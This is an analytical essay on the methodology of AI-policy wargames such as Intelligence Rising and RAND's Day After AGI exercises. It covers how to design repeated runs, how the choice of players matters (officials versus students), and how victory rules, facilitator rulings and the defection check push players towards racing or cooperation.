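No team with a radically transformative system delayed its release over imminent safety concerns, which is the biggest problem for this view. If personal worry about AI decided outcomes, this pool of players should have produced at least a few delays.

The make-up of the groups arguably strengthens this finding. Less worried players would presumably have released even sooner, so a more typical group of executives shouldn't be expected to show more restraint. Two other findings seem less reliable for the same reason. A safety advocate was always present, and company teams spent time persuading governments to care about safety, as one would expect from players who care about it themselves. Both patterns could easily weaken with different players.

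A defender of the view can reply that players bring beliefs about companies as well as about AI. Someone frightened of advanced AI may also expect companies to cut corners, and may therefore play a company that way. Many people who work on AI risk do so partly because they expect a dangerous race. The finding would then match what they predict, even though it isn't what they want.

This reply is plausible, but it makes the view harder to test, because almost any ending will match some belief that the players held. To be testable, the view would need to predict outcomes in advance. Before the game, players could write down how they expect a real AI company to behave under pressure. If those who expected restraint released their systems just as readily as those who expected recklessness, beliefs about companies wouldn't explain the result either.

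Worry about safety can also lead a team to race. A team that has done more safety research than its rivals may conclude that, if someone is going to release a transformative system, the most careful team should be the one to do it. Every team that overestimates its own care will reach the same conclusion. Players' beliefs would matter a great deal in such a game, but a more safety-conscious group wouldn't necessarily produce a more cautious ending.

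The contrast with Two Moonshots may come from the players' different tasks. RAND's players all advised the US president, so nobody played China and the supporters of an understanding never had to find out whether China would agree to one. They could recommend what they believed in without consequences in the game. In Intelligence Rising, a team that waited could lose to rivals in the same room. Personal beliefs may well influence advice more than they influence moves against an opponent. The two exercises also differ in their players, length, roles and rules, so comparing them can't confirm this. Running Two Moonshots with a second team playing China would be a better test, particularly if the players who favoured an understanding had to negotiate it.

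## Whether repeated runs should explore questions or test hypotheses

In exploratory gaming, the organiser wants to find out what people have overlooked, so it helps to invite different kinds of players each time and improve the scenario between runs. In experimental gaming, the organiser wants to know what causes a decision, such as the decision to race, so they must keep the scenario the same except for the factor being tested and randomly assign players to versions.

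### Looking for what others have missed

RAND's Day After AGI series is mainly exploratory. Smith and colleagues doubt that the US government can deal with AGI mostly by making policy in advance, because the effects could be very large and nobody can say what form they will take. They expect policy to develop in response to crises, so they want to know beforehand what officials would need during a crisis. Their analysts look for the questions players try to answer, the capabilities they wish they had and the plans they would want ready.

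To serve this purpose, the exercise is short and needs no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many audiences. Smith and colleagues particularly wanted a broad range of participants because AGI is so uncertain and could affect so many areas. For the rogue-AI runs, they invited people from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence community, mixing technical AI experts with policymakers who had no technical background.

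One of the four groups pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials couldn't rely on their usual channels to coordinate a response. RAND's list of capabilities therefore includes secure communications. If the group's reasoning is sound, the item belongs on the list whether or not the other three groups thought of it. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and in both, players disagreed about whether civilians should help by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Knowing about that disagreement is useful to a planner even though neither group resolved it.

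For this purpose, variety among players can matter more than the number of runs. Suppose only someone who has managed a telephone network would think of the communications problem. Ten more groups of AI policy analysts would probably miss it, while one network manager might raise it in the first half-hour.

In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) describe another benefit, the experience players gain. Readers can put a report aside, but players have to act on what they hear, explain their choices to others and live with the consequences for the rest of the game. Perla and McGrady call this "synthetic experience" and think it prepares leaders for crises that differ in detail from the game. They want designers to focus on the consequences of events rather than their relative probabilities. On this view, an unusual ending isn't a problem, because an official who has watched a hasty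 agreement collapse may start negotiating earlier next time, even if most groups' agreements would have held.

The evidence for this benefit is fairly thin. Perla and McGrady rely partly on an experiment that they admit doesn't prove much. Students read one of two accounts of how George Washington became president, and those who read the more suspenseful one took longer to confirm that he had been the first president.

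They also warn that a game can teach the wrong lesson. In Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, the designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which Perla and McGrady consider far too many. Even with former governors and senior public health leaders as players, the assumption led to a nearly unstoppable catastrophe. Former senator Sam Nunn, who played the president, later told Congress that the game had convinced him the country was unprepared, and more runs with the same assumption would probably have convinced more people.

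### Looking for causes

*Next-generation wargames* (Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, 2018) argues for using games to generate large datasets that researchers can analyse statistically. The approach is appealing for subjects with little or no history to study. Nobody has observed how a race to AGI ends, for example, so researchers can't compare past races as they can past wars.

In *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) list the requirements for an experimental wargame. Researchers must assign players to conditions at random, repeat the game many times and change one thing at a time. They must also record actions in a form that needs little interpretation and avoid hinting at the behaviour they expect. Letchford and colleagues contrast this with games that organisers build mainly for exploration and often run only once, such as a tabletop exercise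 about an AI arms race held by the International Institute for Strategic Studies.

Their own game, SIGNAL, has three players, each leading a fictional country named after a colour. They wanted to know whether certain newer kinds of nuclear weapon make nuclear war more likely. In the control games, the two nuclear powers have only traditional nuclear weapons, and in the others they also have the newer kinds. Fixed rules replace the facilitator's judgement. The countries are abstract so that players respond to the strategic position rather than to their ideas about a particular country. Those ideas would be hard to keep out of a game where Europeans play the Chinese government.

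Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, explain how political scientists can use games to develop theories and to test them. Tecott (2022), summarising their advice in *Article Review 157*, writes that researchers can run "treatment" and "control" games that differ in part of the scenario or in the information players receive. The right design depends on the research question. A more immersive game may produce more realistic behaviour, but it also makes the effect of any single factor harder to isolate.

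Lin-Greenberg and colleagues say that designers should aim for realism rather than prediction. Tecott thinks this understates what the method can do. If researchers learn why people behave as they do in a game, they should be better able to predict what people are likely to do under similar conditions. She agrees that nobody should confidently predict a crisis from a single game, but she suggests that several runs of a well-designed experiment should change a researcher's estimate of how one factor affects another.

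Repeated runs can test hypotheses even though nobody can reset the players. Perla and McGrady write that a game with people in a room is hard to repeat, and impossible to replicate in the way that a computer can repeat a simulation thousands of times with new random numbers. But an experiment can use different groups in each run, as long as they don't differ systematically between conditions, and random assignment provides that. Differences between individual groups then add noise, which more runs can reduce.

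### Two claims from the same six runs

RAND's Two Moonshots scenario had six runs, and its players disagreed about whether the first country to build AGI would gain a large advantage. Suppose six similar runs have 72 players in total, and 30 of them believe in this first-mover advantage. Of those 30, 21 (70%) recommend speeding up American AI development. Of the 42 who doubt the advantage, 15 (36%) recommend the same.

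These runs support the claim that players disagreed about first-mover advantage. That claim needs only reliable notes showing players on both sides. It would still be true if the organiser had edited the scenario between runs or if one group had been full of friends, and no result from a seventh run could make it false.

The claim that belief in first-mover advantage causes racing is much harder to support. The gap between 70% and 36% could arise even if the belief had no effect, for example if half of the players arrived with a strong distrust of China.

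| Players | Believers who recommend speeding up | Doubters who recommend speeding up |
|---|---|---|
| 36 who distrust China | 20 of 24 | 10 of 12 |
| 36 others | 1 of 6 | 5 of 30 |
| All 72 | 21 of 30 | 15 of 42 |

Five in six players who distrust China recommend speeding up, compared with one in six of the others. Within each group, believing in the advantage makes no difference. The overall gap between believers and non-believers appears only because distrustful players are more likely both to believe in the advantage and to want to speed up. An analyst who had asked about distrust could discover this, but players might also differ in ways nobody thought to ask about. Sixty runs with the same mix of players would measure the misleading gap more precisely without explaining it.

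To test the causal claim, an organiser would have to influence the belief. In the briefing, the organiser could tell some groups that the first country to build AGI would probably keep its lead for ten years, and tell the others that its rivals would catch up within six months. The organiser would assign players to groups at random, and then briefings to groups at random, so distrustful players would be equally likely to hear either one. The rest of the scenario would stay the same, and the facilitator would work from a script.

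The organiser would also need to decide before the first run what counts as racing, for example recommending that an American company skip a safety test to release its system sooner. If the groups that heard about a ten-year lead raced more often than the other groups, by more than chance could easily explain, that would be evidence that the briefing caused the difference. Six runs would leave only three groups for each briefing.

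Even a large experiment of this kind would directly test only the effect of the briefing, not the effect of players' beliefs about the size of the advantage. A briefing that describes a ten-year lead might also make the crisis feel more urgent or China seem more threatening. Before the discussion, players could privately write down how large they think the advantage is. If the two briefings produced the same answers but different amounts of racing, the belief probably wouldn't explain the difference.

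An organiser could run far fewer sessions by giving different briefings to people in the same room and collecting their recommendations before anyone spoke. This would reveal only private opinions. Once the discussion began, players would hear about each other's briefings, so the group's decision could not be attributed to either briefing.

### What each side gives up

Defenders of exploration can reply that designers can only standardise what they have already thought of. Letchford and colleagues acknowledge that they had to simplify many actions so that SIGNAL's rules would be quick to learn but complete enough to work without a referee. If players in an AI game had to choose between cards marked "accelerate", "pause" and "share safety research", they could not raise a problem the designers had missed, such as the possibility that the telephones might not work. Any mistakes in a fixed scenario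 must also stay until the experiment is over, whereas an exploratory organiser can correct them the next day.

A good design can reduce this drawback. SIGNAL fixes the effects of military and economic actions but leaves negotiation fairly open, so players can invent their own alliances and arms control agreements. An AI game could similarly let players write any proposal they liked, as long as the organiser decided in advance how to classify them.

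Defenders of experiments can reply that free play makes it hard to tell what caused a result, and that this affects lists of issues too. In some runs, RAND asked players to backcast, or work backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it. Smith and colleagues report that concerns about security and civil rights came up in two exercises that involved backcasting about shutdown switches. Those groups may have cared more about civil rights than the others, or the backcasting may have prompted the concern. This uncertainty makes little difference when compiling a list of issues, but it matters a lot for estimating how often officials think about civil rights in a crisis.

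*Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, an article in War on the Rocks, gives decision-makers the rule of thumb that a wargame isn't the best approach if the answer they want is a number. The advice is sensible for the performance of weapons, which the article is discussing. It is less convincing for decisions, because some facts about how people decide are numbers, such as how often groups race under each of two briefings.

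Exploratory runs can produce hypotheses for later runs to test, and Letchford and colleagues present experimental games as a complement to traditional ones. In RAND's rogue-AI exercise, for example, all four groups wanted to know who had launched the attack, and Smith and colleagues suggest that players in future runs might be able to find out quickly. If RAND gave that ability to a randomly chosen half of the new groups and changed nothing else, it could test whether faster attribution changes what players recommend. Comparing the new groups with the original four would be a much weaker test, because the players, the proposed courses of action and the news about AI would also have changed.

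Smith and colleagues say that once they have enough runs of a single scenario, they will look for trends and use them to judge which policies are best. More runs would help them estimate how often players recommend a policy but would not explain why, and a popular recommendation may still be a bad policy.

| Design | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One free-form run | Players can think of this problem or make this choice | Whether other groups would |
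| Several runs with varied players and an edited scenario | These issues and disagreements came up | How common they are elsewhere, and what caused them |
| Many runs of an unchanged scenario | An estimate of how often groups like these race in it | Why they race |
| Many runs with one feature assigned at random | Whether that feature changes how often they race | Whether it would affect a real government in the same way |

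Random assignment makes the groups comparable with each other, but it doesn't make them resemble a cabinet or a company's board. PolicyEd, an educational site from the Hoover Institution, advises organisers of analytic games to choose players whose expertise and demographics mirror those of real decision-makers. That advice conflicts with RAND's search for breadth, since a group that closely resembled the National Security Council would probably share its blind spots. It may also conflict with the need for many runs, because few people fit that description and they have little time. An organiser could recruit hundreds of students instead and learn a good deal about what makes students race, but the same briefing might not move officials in the same direction. Tecott doubts that even realistic players would think as they would if millions of lives were really at stake.

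## Whether officials, specialists and students decide differently

Students are the obvious substitute when organisers can't recruit officials. Hafner-Burton (2021), in *Elite Decisionmaking and International Law*, writes that many elites (people such as senior policymakers) can't accept the stipends that researchers usually offer. An AI role-play is harder to fill than a survey because about ten of these people have to be free on the same afternoon. If students made much the same decisions, organisers could run most sessions with students and use officials in only a few.

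### Students and military officers

Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006), in *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*, give a reason not to assume that students decide as officers do. They put a counterterrorism decision to a group of military officers, then repeated the experiment with students at an American public university. More than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, while more than 90% of the officers recommended doing something, so the share favouring inaction differed by more than 23 percentage points.

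Mintz and colleagues also found that the officers did less maximising (looking for the best option) and more satisficing (accepting one that is good enough). This could matter in an AI exercise where the facilitator offers a list of possible responses, because players who settle for the first acceptable option will be more sensitive to the order of the list.

Mintz and colleagues conclude that using students to play national security policymakers may bias the results, leading researchers to accept claims that don't hold for real decision-makers or reject claims that do. They allow that students might reasonably stand in for the public.

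The gap is large, but it is unclear what about officers produces it. Officers usually differ from students in age and training, and they chose a military career. Counterterrorism is also closer to an officer's work than to a student's, whereas the release of a dangerous AI system might be equally unfamiliar to both. A preference for action also doesn't necessarily mean a preference for racing. In an AI crisis, it could lead to a faster American programme, a cyberattack on a rival or an urgent call to Beijing.

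### Different choices and different responses

An experiment with students can still be useful even if officials would choose very differently. Suppose an organiser tells some players that the nearest rival is two years behind and others that it is two months behind, then records how many recommend racing. The table shows invented results for students and for two possible populations of officials.

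| Players | Race if the rival is two years behind | Race if the rival is two months behind | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20% | 40% | +20 points |
| Hawkish officials | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| Unmoved officials | 30% | 30% | 0 |

A researcher who studied only the students would conclude that a close rival makes racing 20 points more common. That conclusion would also be true of the hawkish officials, although they race twice as often as the students on average (60% against 30%). It would be false for the unmoved officials, who race exactly as often as the students on average. A researcher who compared only averages would therefore wrongly expect the students' result to apply to the unmoved officials and not to the hawkish ones.

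The difference between the two changes, called the difference-in-differences, undermines the causal finding only if it is well away from zero. It is 20 − 20 = 0 points for the hawkish officials and 0 − 20 = −20 points for the unmoved ones. The averages still matter for estimating how often officials would race, and students would be a poor guide to that if the real officials were hawkish.

A difference in two groups' average choices can make them appear to respond differently to a briefing. If more than 90% of officers already recommend action, a briefing that encourages action can raise that share by less than 10 percentage points, but it could raise the students' share by more than 33. The officers would appear less responsive only because nearly all of them already agreed with the briefing.

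### What 162 comparisons found

Joshua Kertzer (2022) collected experiments that had tested the same treatment on political elites and ordinary citizens, and asked whether the two groups responded differently. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that only 19 of his 162 difference-in-differences estimates (11.7%) were statistically significant after he adjusted for the false positives that so many tests would produce. His result held up in many of the replication's robustness tests.

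This is encouraging for anyone who runs experiments with non-elites. It's also compatible with what Mintz and colleagues found, because their main result concerns what officers and students chose on average, while Kertzer's concerns how much a treatment changed people's choices.

But a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be there. Imagine an experiment with 100 officials and 1,000 members of the public, in which half of each group receives the treatment and opinion on the question is about evenly split. The standard error of the difference-in-differences is

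√(0.25/50 + 0.25/50 + 0.25/500 + 0.25/500) ≈ 0.105.

The two responses would have to differ by about 21 percentage points to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. If the true difference were 15 points, the experiment would detect it only about 30% of the time. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the small number of officials, so adding thousands more citizens would hardly reduce it. Kertzer's result is therefore better evidence against very large differences in response than against moderate ones.

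Guntermann and Lenz report that Kertzer also found elites and the public hold similar foreign policy attitudes after he controlled for their demographic characteristics. He attributes many of the gaps between the two groups to "basic compositional differences" rather than to expertise, according to his abstract as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020).

A difference in age alone can make a group of officials decide differently from a group of students. Suppose that 60% of people over 50 and 40% of younger people favour speeding up AI development to outpace China, whatever their job. If 80% of the officials are over 50, about 56% of them would favour speeding up (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%), compared with 40% of students in their twenties. The officials would appear more hawkish by 16 percentage points, but an organiser could get the same result by inviting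 mostly older people who had never worked in government.

People can share an attitude towards China and still know very different things, such as which agency could order a data centre to shut down. An experiment that asks everyone to choose from the same short list wouldn't detect this difference in knowledge. Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, takes Kertzer to mean that elites argue from their class and demographic biases, which lowers the value of their expertise. That reading leaves out what elites may know that other players don't, so it is too simple a guide to choosing players for an AI exercise.

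The comparison also doesn't cover everyone who plays in AI strategy role-plays. Many players are AI specialists, who may differ from the public in ways that politicians and officials don't. Players also argue for hours before they decide, and their experience might show more in those arguments than in a first answer.

### Temperament and the sense of threat

Occupation may be a poor proxy for the traits that affect decisions. In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues (2014) studied the kind of people who play key roles in negotiating and ratifying treaties. They combined a survey about international trade with experiments from behavioural economics and cognitive psychology to examine how patience and strategic reasoning shape preferences about a treaty's design and whether to ratify it. Two negotiators with the same job could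 therefore want different treaties if they differ in these traits.

Both traits seem relevant to an AI agreement. Suppose a country that pauses loses 2 units of advantage now and gains a benefit worth 3 units two turns later. A player who values each turn at 90% of the one before should accept, because the benefit is worth 3 × 0.9² = 2.43 to them now, while a player who uses 70% should refuse, because it is worth only 3 × 0.7² = 1.47. Strategic reasoning, or anticipating how others will react, matters for a proposal such as inspections, whose value depends on what the rival does next.

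A lack of trust could affect these choices too. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2017) examined how the prospect that others won't comply affects elites' preferences for international cooperation in *No False Promises*. An AI exercise could adapt the question by telling half its groups that the rival had broken an earlier agreement. If this reduced officials' and students' willingness to sign by a similar amount, students would be a reasonable choice for further experiments on trust.

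Curtis Bram, of the University of Texas at Dallas, ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public. All three groups were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the chance. The tendency was strongest among committed ideologues, politicians in highly competitive districts and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening. American party politics is very different from a race with China, but if perceived threat also matters more than holding office in AI exercises, replacing students with officials may affect the results less than changing how threatening the rival seems.

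Organisers can choose players by personality as well as by occupation, as Hermann and Hermann did for the simulation described in *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I* (1967). Designers who recreate 1914 can compare players with leaders whose decisions historians know well. Designers of an AI game that runs through several future elections cannot do this for the later turns, because no one knows who will be in office.

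The organiser of an AI exercise could still use personality in a simpler way, by giving players a short questionnaire about patience when they sign up and forming some teams of patient people and some of impatient ones. The organiser would need several teams of each kind to separate the effect of patience from the quirks of particular people.

### What specialists and officials think about AI and China

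Recent evidence tends to combine results from different professions, so it does little to confirm or refute the common expectation that AI safety researchers worry most about the technology, officials worry most about China, and company staff fall somewhere in between.

*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, carried out in November and December 2025. The 447 respondents were strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries who worked in government, companies, universities and nonprofits, among other places. Asked who would lead in technological innovation in ten years, 47% said the United States and 44% said China. If two respondents were drawn at random, one would name the United States and the other China about 41% of the time (2 × 0.47 × 0.44).

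About three-quarters of those respondents were men, and a similar share were over 50. They still split almost evenly on a question that matters in an AI race, because a player who expects China to overtake the United States has more reason to strike a deal early or to attack. An organiser who put three such strategists on an American team couldn't predict the team's view of China from their profession.

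A mixed group can also agree more than its job titles suggest. In January 2025, Fathom convened 180 leaders from government, business, academia and civil society in Virginia. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops Report 2025* (2025) says that one of the two ideas with particularly strong support was that the United States must lead the world in AI. Players drawn from that guest list could come from four sectors and still largely agree that America should stay ahead.

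Fathom chose the guests, so their consensus doesn't show that officials and executives agree in general. The survey and the workshop suggest that organisers should ask players what they think rather than infer it from their occupations. To find out whether the professions differ, researchers would need to ask safety researchers, company staff and officials the same questions about AI risk and China, and report each group's answers separately.

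### Business and civil society leaders at RAND

RAND has changed the roles as well as the players. In its rogue-AI and Two Moonshots exercises, players advised the US president. Its Infinite Potential series, which includes the Day After AGI exercises, also has a Business and Civil Society scenario. In that scenario, players acted as business and civil society leaders and dealt with challenges arising from AI, according to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), a page on a public discussion site.

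RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* combines 26 games of this scenario and another called Economic Crisis, run between April 2025 and May 2026. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining or unemployment programmes could respond. They repeatedly raised the possibility that a few AI companies would become powerful enough to resist oversight. They also worried that adopting AI quickly to keep up with China could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down could weaken the country's economic and geopolitical position.

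These concerns differ from those in the rogue-AI exercise, where players spent much of their time on who had launched an attack. But the scenarios in the 26 games were about economic disruption, so players of any background would probably have discussed jobs. The players also included former government officials, AI policy experts and think-tank researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia, as well as business and civil society leaders. The difference is therefore weak evidence that business and civil society leaders care more about jobs and corporate power than security officials do.

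Another RAND exercise helps to separate the two explanations. In the seven games that *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers, players acted as government policymakers facing a Chinese influence campaign that exploited Americans' grievances about AI safety and job losses, followed by physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players concluded that the campaign's messages worked because many people already distrusted the government and AI companies. RAND's recommendations include retraining workers, teaching people about AI and obtaining credible safety commitments from AI companies.

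People in government roles took up public trust and displaced workers once the scenario made these part of the crisis. Scenarios seem to have prompted other topics in the same way. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, list better biological surveillance and early warning among the capabilities that the government needs. Few groups would have put these first after a cyberattack on cars. The scenario probably explains which topics come up better than the players' backgrounds do.

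The type of player may still affect decisions. A union leader and a defence official might both raise job losses, but one might want to slow AI adoption and the other might want to pay for retraining and continue. RAND could test this by giving the economic scenario to groups of security officials and the rogue-AI scenario to groups of executives, with the same roles and facilitator for both. If executives playing the president's advisers still recommended something different from officials in the same roles, the difference would be hard to attribute to the scenario.

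The question analysts are studying also affects what they report from a game. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* uses the Business and Civil Society scenario again, along with four others, to draw lessons about losing control of AI. Like the economic report, it covers 26 games, and its dates (June 2025 to February 2026) fall entirely within that report's dates. Some games may therefore be counted in both, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between 52 separate games would be.

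Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, draw on five RAND exercises, interviews and existing literature to describe what businesses and civil society can do about AI risk. For example, insurers and large customers could reward safer developers, and unions could help plan for lost jobs. Cibralic and colleagues set out to find useful roles for these groups, so they were likely to find some. The proposals may be good, but they don't show that executives would carry them out when a competitor was about to overtake their company.

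### Playing someone else

Even a well-chosen official usually has to play someone else, and sometimes has to represent another country. In Intelligence Rising, many Western players were less comfortable in Chinese roles, and even Americans struggled to switch between parties.

These limits matter most when someone draws conclusions about how countries behave. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about the effects of AGI on relations between states, and presents lessons about how nations might behave while developing and deploying it. These lessons depend on the players knowing how a national leadership would react, because otherwise the game shows only what these players believe about nations.

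Researchers could test how well players portray other people in cases where they know how the real people decide. For example, they could give students the counterterrorism problem from Mintz and colleagues and ask them to answer as military officers. If a third of the students still recommended doing nothing, they would be poor stand-ins for officers. If more than 90% recommended action, they would at least know that officers tend to favor it.

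A portrayal that matches the average is useful in an experiment only if it also changes with the situation, by about as much as the real person's decision would. Students who think officers always act could reach the right percentage by recommending action every time, but they would miss the circumstances in which a real officer holds back.

Chinese leaders' real decisions are much harder to get. An organiser could disguise a past crisis, ask players what the Chinese government would do and compare their answers with what it did. People who had studied or worked in China might do better than other players, and the comparison would show by how much. Accurate answers would still be limited evidence that players could predict decisions about AGI, because no past crisis closely resembles an AGI crisis.

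Repeating the game doesn't correct a mistake the players share. Suppose China's leaders would accept inspections in 60% of situations like the one in the game, but Western players believe the figure is 20% and play accordingly. Fifty runs would then produce fairly consistent estimates of around 20%, and that consistency might make people more confident in the wrong figure.

A mistaken portrayal of one team also affects the others. If the China team refuses every inspection, the American team has little choice but to race or accept a loss, even if real American officials are playing it. An observer might conclude that officials tend to race, when these players were responding sensibly to an unrealistic opponent. Recruiting better players for only one side may therefore help less than it seems.

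American party politics is an easier problem, because organisers can invite people from both parties. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* quotes an account of five exercises on how authoritarian parts of Donald Trump's agenda might play out if he won the election. The 175 participants included Republicans, Democrats and independents. Some had served in Trump's first administration or in earlier Republican and Democratic ones. Their roles included cabinet secretaries, law enforcement officers and members of Congress.

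An AI game could borrow this method for its elections. When the presidency changes hands, people from the other party could take over the American team, so that nobody has to change political outlook within minutes. Like a real new administration, the new players wouldn't have taken part in earlier negotiations and might feel less bound by them. Party veterans might portray their own side too kindly, but they should know more about how it makes decisions.

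### How an AI exercise could test player type

No AI strategy role-play appears to have randomly varied the type of player. Comparing existing runs can't isolate the effect of player type, as the 43 Intelligence Rising games show. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that existing groups arranged 38 of the games for their own members, while the other five took place at conferences where the players didn't already know each other. Players' experience of AI also varied mostly between games rather than within them. Comparing insurers with students would therefore also mean comparing colleagues with classmates, and often one facilitator with another.

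If officials, AI company staff and students all agree to take part, an organiser can randomly assign each session to one of the three groups. A second draw determines whether the rival is two years or two months behind. The scenario, role briefs and facilitator stay the same. The result would show whether replacing one kind of player with another changes decisions, which is what an organiser needs to know when choosing whom to invite. It wouldn't isolate the effect of the job, because jobs can't be randomly assigned and the groups would also differ in age and politics.

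This design has six combinations, and each needs several sessions, so finding enough officials would be the main obstacle. An easier first step is to compare the recommendations that players write down before the discussion, since a few dozen officials could then be enough to detect a large difference. This test would miss any effect of experience that appears only once players start to argue.

Mixed groups need a separate test, because a student may defer to an official without sharing the official's view. The organiser could randomly add one official to half of the student groups and compare what the students recommend in private before and after the discussion. If students in the groups with an official moved much further towards the official's position than the other students did, adding one official could change the result of a student exercise.

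## How facilitators, rules and role briefs push players towards racing or cooperation

The same students or officials might also decide differently if the organiser changed what counts as winning, how fast AI advances or what the role briefs say. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the rules of Intelligence Rising in enough detail to judge which way most of them probably push players. The researchers don't compare games that differ in only one rule, so the size of each effect is unknown.

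### Winning, losing and running out of turns

One way to win Intelligence Rising is to get far enough ahead of the other teams in one kind of power, so weakening a rival is as useful as growing stronger. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain tends to be another's loss, though this isn't written in the rules. They aren't surprised that players deceive each other in such a game.

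The victory conditions therefore probably push players towards racing. A US team that gives up some cyber power to reassure China moves further from a possible victory, and under the rules it benefits only if the gesture helps to prevent a collective loss.

The rule that everyone loses if global stability reaches zero should push players towards cooperation. In an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, stability falls from seven out of ten to two or three by the fourth turn. With stability that low, rivals might decide to negotiate, but the leading company might also decide that the game is nearly over and that it should release its system now.

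The scoring probably doesn't fully explain the racing. Players of the earlier structured game were already concentrating on more advanced AI before the designers formalised the victory and loss conditions for the online version. But those players had a technology tree and may have assumed that the goal was to advance through it. The designers also simplified the tree when they moved online, so comparing the two versions wouldn't isolate the effect of the scoring. Removing the victory for a lead in power from a random half of new games would isolate that effect.

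The game's sped-up AI progress also leaves players less time to negotiate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think players have the best chance of a good ending if they recognise the problem early, build trust over years and eventually sign a treaty with rigorous verification. Suppose rivals have a 20% chance of reaching such a treaty each turn. They would reach it within eight turns 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸), but within four turns only 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). Equally willing players would therefore fail more than twice as often if the technology arrived four turns sooner.

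Rapid progress could also frighten players into talking earlier, so a fast pace might lead to either more or fewer agreements. Even if the pace was realistic, nobody knows how many agreements a slower game would have produced.

Two other rules probably discourage cooperation. Each government gets two policy actions per turn, so using one to set up inspections leaves only one for everything else. Moves are also simultaneous and can be secret, so a team that holds back can't see whether its rivals are doing the same. Both rules may be realistic, since presidents have limited attention and governments keep secrets.

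### The facilitator as a player

Downes-Martin (2011) argues in *Adjudication* that adjudicators, who decide the consequences of players' moves, are often the most powerful players in the game. In a conventional battle, the adjudicator can use physics and the statistics of past fighting to work out what could happen, and then only has to pick one of the possibilities or roll dice. No such statistics exist for a new kind of strategic crisis, so the adjudicator must first decide what is possible, then what happens, and then what each team learns about it, while knowing no more than the players about how such a crisis works.

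His argument fits a race to transformative AI well, because nobody has seen one. Downes-Martin (2013), in an article also called *Adjudication*, limits the criticism to games that explore unfamiliar problems, excluding those that teach officers about well-understood ones. The criticism still applies to Intelligence Rising, although it is mainly a teaching game, because its subject isn't well understood.

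Some facilitator rulings directly affect the pressure to race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that a facilitator can introduce a scientific breakthrough as an independent discovery, after which several teams may be able to build a transformative system on the same turn. A leading company that had time to wait now has competitors. The facilitator may have a good reason for the ruling, because real scientists often make the same discovery independently, but the pressure still came from the facilitator.

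The extra checks that facilitators impose on American nationalisation may have a similar effect. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that nationalisation, especially alongside international agreements, is the most effective way to solve the coordination problem. If they are right, making nationalisation harder for the US team also makes a coordinated ending less likely.

Facilitators also nudge players towards caution. Offering teams the chance to delay a release probably made them more likely to delay than if they had needed to think of it themselves, so it is more striking that no team delayed over imminent safety concerns.

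The final dice roll for safety could push players towards cooperation or racing. Stating the odds might make the danger more vivid. A player who needs a three or higher on one die knows the chance of disaster is one in three, whereas a player who hears only that the safety research is incomplete might guess 5% or 50%. But rolling a die could also encourage racing by making a catastrophe feel like a lost bet.

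Restraint could seem pointless to players if a die roll still decides whether a release fails after they have agreed to slow down. If a release under a treaty fails on a one and a hurried release fails on a one or a two, the treaty halves the risk, but a player may mostly notice that both choices end with a die roll. Facilitators could test how much this matters by announcing the odds before the decision in some games and after it in others.

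Downes-Martin recommends that analysts study adjudicators the way they study players. He describes a 2009 nuclear wargame in which the US Naval War College recorded what message each team meant to send with its actions and what message its adversary received. The analysts didn't collect the same information from the adjudicators, although he thinks they could easily have.

As a simpler first step, the facilitator of an AI exercise could write down the odds and reasoning behind each important ruling, and a second facilitator could later rule on the same moves without seeing the first one's answers. This comparison wouldn't require new players. If one facilitator gave a secret data centre an 80% chance of escaping inspectors and the other gave it 30%, whether a treaty survived would depend heavily on who ran the session.

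Downes-Martin also doubts that players' decisions in a game predict what they would do in reality, because people are bad at estimating how they would act with different information. He expects their beliefs to be more stable, and would rather analyse why they made a decision than what they decided. He presents this as a hypothesis and supports it with general psychology, not with comparisons between games and later crises. It's therefore a reason to record players' reasoning, but not to ignore their choices.

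### The defection check

Intelligence Rising has an optional rule called the defection check. When teams sign a treaty, the facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply or try to cheat, and usually at least one cheats. The facilitator also indicates how easy cheating would be, based on how much effort went into verification.

The check probably makes cheating more common. A team that signed in good faith may not have thought about breaking its promise until the facilitator asked. It doesn't have to invent a method, and it can answer without facing the people it just negotiated with. The question also makes cheating seem like a normal move in the game.

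On the other hand, real leaders have advisers who would raise the possibility, and a treaty that survives only because nobody thought of breaking it isn't very reassuring. The check also gives players a reason to care about verification, and teams that know about it in advance might insist on better inspections. The rule could therefore encourage cheating on weak treaties but also lead players to write stronger ones.

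Even frequent breaches don't imply that most parties cheat. If four parties decide independently and each cheats with probability *p*, the probability of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴.

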